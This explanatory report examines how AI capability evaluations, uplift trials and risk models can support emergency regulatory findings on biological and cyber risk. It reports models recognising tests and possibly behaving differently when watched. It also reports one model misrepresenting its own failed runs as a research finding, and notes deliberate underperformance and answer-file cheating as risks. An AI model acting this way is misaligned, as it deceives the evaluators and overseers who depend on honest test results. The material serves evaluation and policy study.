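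Anthropic does not define the ± sign in its scores. If it means the spread of individual scores, the 95% interval for the uplift from Claude Opus 4 is roughly 1.7 to 3.8 times. If it means a 95% margin for each average, the interval is roughly 1.4 to 4.4 times. On either reading, the model very probably improved the plans, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The trial provides less evidence about whether anyone could carry out a plan, and Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real-world scenarios.

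### A trial in a real laboratory

The research organization Active Site tested whether novices could do the physical work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 76 had only the internet, and 77 also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. Participants worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged their results didn't know who had used a model.

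The researchers had registered completion of all three core tasks as their main measure in advance. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The relative uplift was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so access to models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The result is more precise in absolute terms. The difference was about −1.4 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −9 to +6. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models would not let, say, a fifth of novices do work they otherwise couldn't, but it is poor evidence about whether the models doubled a small chance of success, which could matter if many people were trying.

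The researchers had expected 18.8% of participants to finish without models and 40.4% with them. Far fewer did, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting one of 3. A developer who cited the trial as proof of no uplift would be overstating its result.

Other measures favored the group with models. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping living cells healthy, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger and statistically significant. However, only one of several tasks showed such a gap, and excluding people who stopped attending can upset the balance that random assignment created. More people with models than without completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

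Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of any improvement. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered comparison. It could still help an official show that access to AI probably improved success, but not that the improvement was large.

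### Why written and laboratory results differ

METR (2026) recounts that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But novices with o3 and other leading models finished the laboratory work no more often than novices without them.

Part of the explanation is that experts write the questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when the answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and materials to use, and people with models requested the correct materials at about the same rate as people without them. About 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although images can help diagnose a failed experiment. People who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture.

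Text is also a poor way to teach some physical skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Uplift in percentage points also depends on how many steps a trial covers. Suppose a project needs a good plan and then successful bench work. A model raises the share of novices with a good plan from 20% to 60%, but only 10% of people with a good plan succeed at the bench, with or without the model. A written trial would show an uplift of 40 points. A laboratory trial would show success rising from 2% to 6%, an uplift of 4 points, and with 75 people in each group it would probably not detect the difference. The two results would seem to conflict, even though the model had the same effect on planning and tripled the success rate in both trials.

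Other laboratory work has been more favorable to the models. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that models made non-experts almost five times more likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus than they were with the internet alone. UK AISI also found that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The second result does not necessarily show uplift, because the novices might have succeeded without the model. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the novices without a model succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult.

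People's impressions of how much a model helped them can't replace a comparison group. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports on an exercise for Anthropic's November 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. They may be right, but in the Active Site trial, people without models became more convinced over time that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced.

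### How quickly trial results go out of date

The Active Site trial tested models from mid-2025. Developers released two newer models during the trial and several more before Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session. The researchers warn against using these results as a worst-case estimate, partly because later models and better tools could help novices more.

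*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that UK AISI commissioned from RAND, a research institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with AI tools. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. The uplift estimates for completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI.

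The safeguards were on in this trial, and half the participants with AI access had at least one request refused. The results therefore reflect the product with its safeguards more than the model's full ability. An official deciding whether existing safeguards are enough would want this kind of result.

In a June 2026 follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues compared AI agents with the human participants. They concluded that AI available by April had made hacking capabilities far more widely available than the 2025 models did, even to people without special expertise. An agent can carry out an attack itself, so a novice no longer has to understand and apply each piece of advice. The first trial was well designed, but an official who relied on it in July 2026 would have been using results for outdated models.

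*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials. One solution it describes is to create standard collections of tasks and test setups with recorded versions, which would make it easier to repeat a trial on a newer model. Speed would still be a problem in an emergency. The Active Site trial's laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks, longer than the 45 days that a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last.

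### Company thresholds are decision rules

Developers set thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In the planning trial, Anthropic judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 times, or 80 percentage points, would create significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the lower threshold, but close enough that the company decided it couldn't rule out the need for its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which are stricter safeguards and security measures.

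No model could have reached the upper threshold of 5 times in that trial. The group without Claude scored 25%, so even perfect plans from the participants with Claude would have produced only a fourfold uplift, or 75 percentage points. A developer therefore couldn't fairly cite the gap between the measured uplift of 2.53 times and the threshold as a margin of safety.

Anthropic later called its use of the stricter protections "a precautionary decision", saying it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the original announcement, which described the step as "precautionary and provisional". The Benzene plurality rejected this kind of reasoning as a basis for a legal finding, but a company can sensibly act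 on it, because unnecessary safeguards do far less harm than failing to apply necessary ones.

Anthropic showed the same caution in the September 2026 system card. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model crosses CB-1, but treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as if it did. It judged the catastrophic risk remaining with safeguards in place to be low but "still not negligible". An official could use that judgment as evidence about risk, since it is the developer's own. The decision to treat the model as crossing CB-1 is weaker evidence, and if officials routinely treated such decisions as admissions, developers would have a reason to stop making them.

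Some thresholds aren't numerical. A model crosses Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. The company decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 didn't cross it. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher score would have changed the answer. Without a specified score, a court reviewing a finding based on CB-2 couldn't check a result against a limit and would have to rely on the experts' explanation of their judgment.

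Thresholds for hacking capability can also reflect a model's benefits. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), companies must consider how much their models help defenders, since attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. Two developers could therefore agree on a model's ability to attack networks and still set different thresholds because they disagree about its value to defenders. The July FRONTIER bill doesn't include weighing defensive benefits in the Secretary's finding, so an official who borrowed a company's threshold would need to know whether the company had already taken them into account.

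## Objections to the validity of evaluations

A score supports a finding only if the test measured what its designers say it measured. A developer facing an emergency order will argue that the tests exaggerate what its model can do, and critics will argue that the developer's own reassuring tests missed something. An official has to work out whether each flaw raises or lowers the score. Flaws that raise scores weaken a finding of danger. If a test has flaws that lower scores, a high score is still evidence of danger, but a low score is weaker support for a claim of safety.

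### Measuring the wrong ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers claim it measures. A written virology quiz, for example, may measure recall of published papers more than laboratory skill. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard test sets for language models) from leading research conferences. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% had any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. Most of the papers defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

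Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same thing ranked the models in the same order. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with one another, so both may measure a single general ability. Tests of safety behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, often agreed only weakly with one another. The rankings from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The question doesn't give enough information to tell, so a model that answers "John" may be prejudiced or may just reason badly.

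A test labeled "weapons knowledge" could mostly measure general ability. If so, each new model will score higher whether or not it has learned anything about weapons, and the scores will exaggerate the weapons danger. A test can also understate the danger by leaving out something the model does well.

Neither study covers the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk. Bean and colleagues reviewed conference papers, so they may have missed tests that companies publish without peer review. Desai and colleagues left out any task that takes more than one exchange, which excludes the cyber ranges that UK AISI uses. The objection is much stronger against question sets than against cyber ranges, because testers can see a model doing something close to the dangerous act when it takes over a simulated network.

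### Poor transfer to real work

The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments, with about as much background as a new employee would get. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

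A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored an average of 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. An official who compared them only by benchmarks would have missed this difference.

Benchmarks can mislead in this way even when their designers aim for realism. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three benchmarks of economically valuable digital work and found that the tasks were still well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone planning an attack is not given tasks like these, so this flaw tends to make scores overstate real danger.

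But a criminal's work doesn't have to satisfy an employer, and a break-in can be clumsy and still succeed. Epoch allowed each model one attempt without human help, while an attacker can retry and correct mistakes. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If testers keep dropping the tasks that models master, the remaining tasks will always make models look incapable.

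### Weak elicitation

An evaluation can understate a model's ability if the testers don't give the model good tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an early test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. When another project gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

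Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so it casts doubt on a developer's negative results but not on an official's positive ones. Developers can reply that, for misuse, testers only have to get more out of a model than attackers will, not find the limit of what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, because testers can remove the safeguards and train the model on the task, which ordinary users often can't do. But once the weights are public or stolen, attackers can do the same and take as long as they like.

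Testers can also put too much effort into an evaluation. If ten specialists spend six months building tools for a model, its score may overstate what an extortion gang could do with it. The testers' effort should match what the attacker in the threat model could put in.

### Contamination

A model's training data may include the test questions or close copies of them, in which case its score will be higher than it would be on new problems. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems. Scores can become inflated without anyone cheating, because developers keep the training methods that improve scores on a popular test, and over time their models become specially suited to it.

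Hacking test results are open to challenge because many tests use flaws that researchers have already published, which a model may have seen before. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, the model scored 100%. OpenAI recognized that earlier exposure might have affected the result, so it built another version using only flaws from June to August 2026.

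New test material can be hard to compare with old. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game almost ten years old, and then on its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the old game and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate alone doesn't rule out contamination. But top human players win an estimated 85% of runs in the old game and 95% in the sequel. The model therefore reached about 20% of the human rate in the old game and 37% in the sequel, which suggests that memorized advice wasn't the main reason for its success.

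For some threats, it hardly matters whether the model memorized the answer. Criminals often attack computers whose owners haven't installed an available fix, and a model that remembers a published attack can help them. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, a developer could argue that such help is already publicly available. An official relying on a test of old flaws would have to show that the model added something beyond the public information, such as adapting the attack to a different system.

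### Models that recognize a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each closed model family, the newest model did best.

A model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily notice one unprompted and act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports internal signals that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six downloadable models it examined. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model had recognized a test. An official who reads the transcripts therefore can't rule out that a model recognized the test. The paper also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because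 the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the results would have been unreliable.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats evaluation awareness as several partly related things. If a developer responds that its model shows no such awareness, the claim means little until the developer specifies which of these things it measured.

In tests of how a model chooses to behave, the model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. The model may behave well because it thinks it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that nothing real is at stake. Capability tests are more reliable in one respect, because a model can deliberately fail to break into a network but can't fake the ability to do it. It might cheat, for example by finding the answer in a file the testers forgot to hide, but they can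 check the logs for that. Awareness therefore mainly makes low scores less reliable. Training a model to do its best on the task makes a low score more convincing, but this works only where testers have correct examples to train it on.

### Unreliable grading

Many tests now use one AI model to grade another. Desai and colleagues found that having the same answer and grading format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as having the same subject. A multiple-choice test of refusals ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like AI-graded refusal tests. Hong found that models in Epoch's November tests preferred their own output to better human work, so an AI grader may be too generous to answers that resemble its own.

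Human experts disagree with each other too. Two of Bean and colleagues' reviewers independently assessed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Judging whether a novice's weapons plan would work is probably harder than describing a published paper.

Grading errors can move a score up or down, but in an uplift trial they partly cancel out if graders don't know who used the model. Suppose the graders in Anthropic's planning trial gave everyone 10 points too many, so that the true averages were 15% and 53% instead of 25% and 63%. The absolute uplift would still be 38 points, but the relative uplift would be 3.5 times instead of 2.5. An official who expects this kind of error should rely more on the absolute uplift than on the relative uplift.

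Some tests need no judgment to grade, for example when the only question is whether the model retrieved a hidden file. For the others, at least two graders should work separately, and the report should include their disagreements.

### Testers whom the developer pays or chooses

The best evidence on testers paid by the companies they test comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

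AI companies have a similar reason to prefer lenient testers. The July FRONTIER bill would have the largest companies hire their own assessors, though from a licensed pool. A legislature could copy the Gujarat system by assigning assessors at random and paying them from a fee on developers.

When developers evaluate their own models, the bias usually favors them, so an alarming result deserves extra weight. That extra weight isn't always warranted, because companies also advertise their models' abilities, and a perfect score on a hacking test may impress customers as well as worry regulators. Excluding developers from testing would also lose their knowledge of their models, which often lets them elicit more capability than an outsider with limited access can.

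### What passing and failing prove

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* for November 11 that, in a controlled test, the downloadable model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backward from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. A later failure wouldn't change the fact that the model did this under those conditions. If it had failed, a small budget or poor tools might have been the reason. Barnett and Thiergart make the general point that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound.

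A developer can fairly object that an evaluation shows only what a model can do under the conditions tested. Kimi K3's success on a network without active defenders, for example, doesn't show that it would get past a security team watching for intruders.

The difficulty of a test matters as much as its result. A failure is reassuring only if the test is easier than the real task, so that a model that fails it almost certainly can't do the task. The test should be about as hard as the real task if a pass is to be treated as alarming.

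| Type of test | If the model passes | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified | It has the ability under easy conditions, which may overstate real danger | Good evidence that it lacks the ability, if elicitation was strong |
| Realistic | Strong evidence of real danger | Weak evidence of safety, since one unlucky obstacle may have stopped it |

Even when evaluators elicit a model's abilities well, its failure on an easy test can be misleading if it could cause the harm without the tested skill. For example, a model that can't write malware might still talk an employee into giving up a password.

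Developers mostly use simplified tests, so an official who needs a finding of danger has to run a harder test or find other evidence of how the simplified test differs from a real attack.

### Should regulators require developers to justify their assumptions?

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a developer shouldn't be able to cite evaluations as proof of safety unless it publishes the assumptions behind them and justifies those assumptions to outside experts. For an existing model, the developer would have to show that the testers considered every relevant threat, that a model that fails the test can't do the dangerous task, and that elicitation was adequate. Claims about future models need more assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough to act on. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions,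 and they want regulators to halt development when the justification is inadequate.

The case for declaring assumptions is strong, because listing them takes the developer little effort and gives outsiders something definite to check. In October 2026, Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks. It rated one verified and three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

Justification is more contentious because it may be impossible, in which case the result depends on who carries the burden. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, a developer that couldn't justify its assumptions would have to wait for approval. If a court demanded the same justification from the Secretary before an emergency order, the government would lose and the model would stay on the market. Barnett and Thiergart wrote about claims of safety, so a developer would misuse their argument by citing it to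 defeat a finding of danger. They also think tests are worth running even when nobody can justify the assumptions.

A regulator who rejects flawed evaluations has to rely instead on the amount of computing used in training, experts' forecasts, the company's assurances and reports of harm that has already happened. Even an inflated score on practice networks is better evidence of hacking ability than the number of training operations. It makes sense to ask whether a test improves on the other available evidence, and then to act no more drastically than the combined evidence supports. But this comparison doesn't lower the statutory standard, so the Secretary can't issue the order if the best available evidence doesn't show an imminent catastrophic risk.

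### Flawed science in courts and agencies

Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia who had smoked for about eight years, developed lung cancer at 37. He blamed PCBs, toxic chemicals that had contaminated the fluid in the transformers he worked on. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumors after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. They also cited four studies of people, but one didn't mention PCBs, and the people in another had also eaten toxic rice oil. The trial judge excluded the experts' opinions. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that this was within the judge's discretion, because a court may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion".

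Federal judges screen expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires the party offering the expert to show that the opinion is more likely than not reliable. If a witness predicted mass deaths based only on a 60% score on practice networks, the gap between the evidence and the opinion would be at least as wide as the one in *Joiner*.

Agencies don't have to apply Rule 702. Even in formal hearings, the Administrative Procedure Act lets them receive "any oral or documentary evidence" that is relevant and not needlessly repetitive. Justice Stevens, dissenting in part in *Joiner*, pointed out that EPA assesses risks the way Joiner's experts did, by weighing a body of imperfect studies. An agency can use such studies if it discloses their flaws and explains how much weight it gives them. If it ignores a serious flaw that someone has pointed out, a reviewing court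 may strike down the decision as arbitrary.

EPA's emergency order on DCPA also depended on an animal study, but the gap between evidence and conclusion was much smaller than in *Joiner* because EPA had compared the harmful dose in rats with workers' estimated exposure. For an AI model, the equivalent would be to compare the test conditions with the networks or laboratories that attackers would face.

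The choice of decision-maker in an AI law therefore affects which evaluations the government can use. Under Anthropic's draft, a federal judge would decide, so the developer could ask the judge to exclude the government's expert under *Joiner*. Judges who sit without a jury often hear doubtful testimony and discount it later, so exclusion would be less likely than in a jury trial. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could rely on the same expert's report but would have to address its weaknesses honestly in the written finding.

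### What would give a result more weight

Testers should settle on their methods before they see any results. If they run 20 independent tests and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. An official who sees only the alarming result would be misled. A preregistered plan would state which tests the team will run, how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and what counts as a pass. Testers can still report unexpected results, but they should label them as exploratory and repeat the test.

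Independent replication helps most when the second team uses different tasks. Two teams that use the same unrealistic network will get the same inflated score. If a model also does well on a network that another team designed and graded differently, the first result is less likely to come from a quirk of the first test.

A report should also describe the elicitation effort in enough detail for an outsider to judge it: the computing budget, tools, staff time, and whether testers removed safeguards or trained the model on the task. A chart of score against effort would be especially useful. If the score was still rising when the testers stopped, a low result is weak evidence of what a patient attacker could achieve. A low result is more reassuring if the score had leveled off well before then, though somebody may still invent a better method.

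The hardest evidence to get is a comparison of test scores with real incidents. If a set of tests validly ranks models by hacking ability, the high-scoring models should turn up in real attacks more often than their share of users would predict. Catastrophes are too rare to compare, so researchers would have to use smaller crimes, and they would miss many attacks by people running models on their own computers. The incident reports that California requires could supply some of the data if the state asked developers to include the model's earlier test scores.

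## From capability to a probability of harm

Even a perfectly valid test leaves out how many people will attempt an attack and whether they can get the model to help them. A threat model has a place for both. For misuse, its simplest numerical form has four terms:

- N is the number of serious attempts per year to cause the harm.
- a is the share of those attempts in which the attacker gets effective access to the model's dangerous abilities, past any safeguards.
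- p0 is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model.
- p1 is the chance that it succeeds with the model.

The model then adds N × a × (p1 − p0) expected events per year. The difference p1 − p0 is the absolute uplift for the whole attack, from first plan to final damage. The uplift trials described earlier covered much shorter tasks.

### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose 20 groups a year seriously try to carry out a cyberattack that would cause more than $1 billion in damage, and a quarter of them can get a new model to help. An attempt has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 0.4% chance with it. The model then adds about 20 × 0.25 × (0.004 − 0.001) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, to the yearly risk. Over the 45 days that a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last, it adds about 0.18 points.

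The fourfold uplift raises the yearly risk by only three quarters because most of the attackers can't use the model. Without the model, 20 attempts with a 0.1% chance each give a yearly risk of about 2%. With it, 15 attempts still have a 0.1% chance and five have a 0.4% chance, for a total of about 3.5%.

Other inputs give very different answers.

| Invented case | N | a | p0 | p1 | Added risk per year | Added risk over 45 days |
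|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.025% | 0.003% |
| Middle | 20 | 0.25 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.18% |
| High | 60 | 0.8 | 0.1% | 2% | about 60% | about 11% |

In the high case, the formula gives 0.912 expected events a year. Some years would have two or more events, so the chance of at least one in a given year is lower than 91%. If the events are independent, that chance is 1 − e^(−0.912), or about 60%.

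The high case has about 3,600 times as many expected events as the low one. N accounts for a factor of 12, a for 16, and the uplift for 19. Even if an evaluation established that p1 was 0.4%, the added risk could still be anywhere from 0.075% to about 13% a year, depending on N and a. Capability evaluations mainly inform p1. Tests of the safeguards help estimate a, but N depends on what criminals want to do, which we can't learn by testing the model.

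The formula also treats N as fixed, although a capable model may prompt attempts by people who would not otherwise have tried. If ten more groups attempt the attack because the model makes it look feasible, and all ten have access, they add another 4 points, raising the total addition from 1.5 points to 5.5.

The 45-day figure suits a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where a suspension removes about 45 days of risk. If an order delays the release of a model's weights and the government then prevents the release, the order has also helped avoid the added risk in every later year.

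### Baselines from past incidents

N and p0 are hard to estimate separately, but their product is the number of successful attacks per year without the model. The formula then becomes that number × a × (relative uplift − 1). In the middle case, this is 2% × 0.25 × 3, which is again 1.5%. So if officials know how many attacks succeed each year without the model, they don't need to know how many attempts fail.

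For common crimes, researchers can roughly count the successes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Nine of the 20 authors worked at SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management. The team took its baselines from police and government reports, security companies' data and case studies, mostly from a period when attackers made little use of AI. An outside expert reviewed each baseline. The data were still poor, because victims often keep attacks quiet and attackers rarely publicize their failures.

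A baseline without AI is also becoming harder to observe. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers are bringing AI into their operations in ways outsiders can't easily see. Public databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. In a few years, recruiting people for an uplift trial may be the only way to learn what attackers can do without AI.

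There are few past catastrophes from which to estimate a probability. If a kind of attack has never happened in 50 years, its yearly probability could still be as high as about 6%, by the same rule that applies to a test with no successes. We can't use such a record to tell a risk of 0.1% a year from one of 1%.

### Asking experts what AI changes

Murray and colleagues estimated p1 from a benchmark score using expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting experts' probability estimates. They first split each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, and multiplied the steps' chances of success. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model raises the chance to 80% for two of those steps, the attack succeeds 8% of the time.

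Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached gave estimates for one scenario, in which a gang of about ten people extorts money from small and medium-sized companies. The experts imagined an AI model that could solve hacking exercises up to a certain difficulty. For each quantity in the risk model, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed and revised their answers. With ten quantities and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round.

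The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage per attack than about the chances of success. This may be partly because a probability, unlike a count, can't exceed 100%. Still, they disagreed most about quantities that a capability evaluation hardly informs. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

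For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different security specialists. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and their estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes less than a tenth of the human experts'. An official who relied on the simulated experts alone could badly underestimate the danger.

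In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. It lowered the estimate in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off some of the worst outcomes and reduced the average. That part of the decrease came from the method and isn't evidence that AI reduces the damage from espionage.

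These models estimate average yearly damage, whereas the AI laws concern single incidents above $1 billion. A 1% chance of a $10 billion attack and a certain loss of $100 million have the same average, but only the first could be a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may want to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount, and that their method handles extreme losses poorly. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and a developer would quote that advice if a finding relied on those numbers.

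### Estimates for biological attacks

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, supposes that a trial finds a model lets an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and that an expert panel rates the attack plans it helps to write as satisfactory. Righetti then estimates how many people could make a virus without being stopped, how many of them would try in a given year, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic.

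His estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, before any new safeguards. The 90% ranges, 0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13%, overlap considerably. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. They read a draft of his reasoning before giving their own numbers, so their agreement is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would be.

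In Righetti's model, the number of people able to carry out such an attack grows elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold. He assumes that the people who gain the ability are less likely to use it than the biology PhDs who already had it. He also assumes that they become twice as likely to try once it is easier. Raising either ability or willingness alone had a much smaller effect than raising both. An assessment that changes only p1 can therefore miss much of the added risk.

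The uncertainty grows along the chain. The reviewers' typical range spanned about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic, and three for expected deaths.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

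The experts were forecasting for a world in which AI had progressed much faster than they expected. Many other things would probably be different in that world, including the abilities of other models, so the 1.2-point difference doesn't measure how much o3 raised the risk. Their answers are also somewhat inconsistent. The median estimate was 1.25% for a scenario in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesize influenza, which sounds far more dangerous than a high score on a written test. Estimates like these can support a claim that the risk is nearer 1% than 0.1%, but not a comparison between 1.25% and 1.5%.

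### Access past safeguards

The cyber risk models leave out *a*, the chance that an attacker gets access to the AI, because Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has full use of it. They note that determined attackers could still get around the safeguards on leading models, and that anyone who wants to account for better safeguards can multiply by *a*. Leaving it out makes little difference for a model whose weights are public, since *a* is then close to 1, but it could overstate the added risk several times over for a well-guarded commercial model.

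In the scenario with the 1.25% risk, the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey estimated that safeguards would lower the risk to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. Governments would have to require leading models to stay closed and well protected against misuse, and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The reduction that came from lowering a can't be separated out from the survey results, because DNA screening stops attackers who already have the model's help and so lowers p1.

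A developer's own data may be better evidence. If specialists hired to defeat the safeguards succeed on 2 of 40 working days, and the developer usually bans such accounts within hours, a is probably low for amateurs but may still be high for a patient group with many accounts. An official would therefore want separate values of a, p0 and p1 for each kind of attacker in the threat model. The groups that get past safeguards are likely to be the more skilled ones, who may need the model less.

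### What "materially contribute" compares

Under California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, there must be a material risk that the model will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. The full formula estimates that risk, and the size of the contribution depends on the gap between p0 and p1. A model could contribute heavily to any attack that used it and still pose little risk if hardly anyone tries such attacks or gets past the safeguards.

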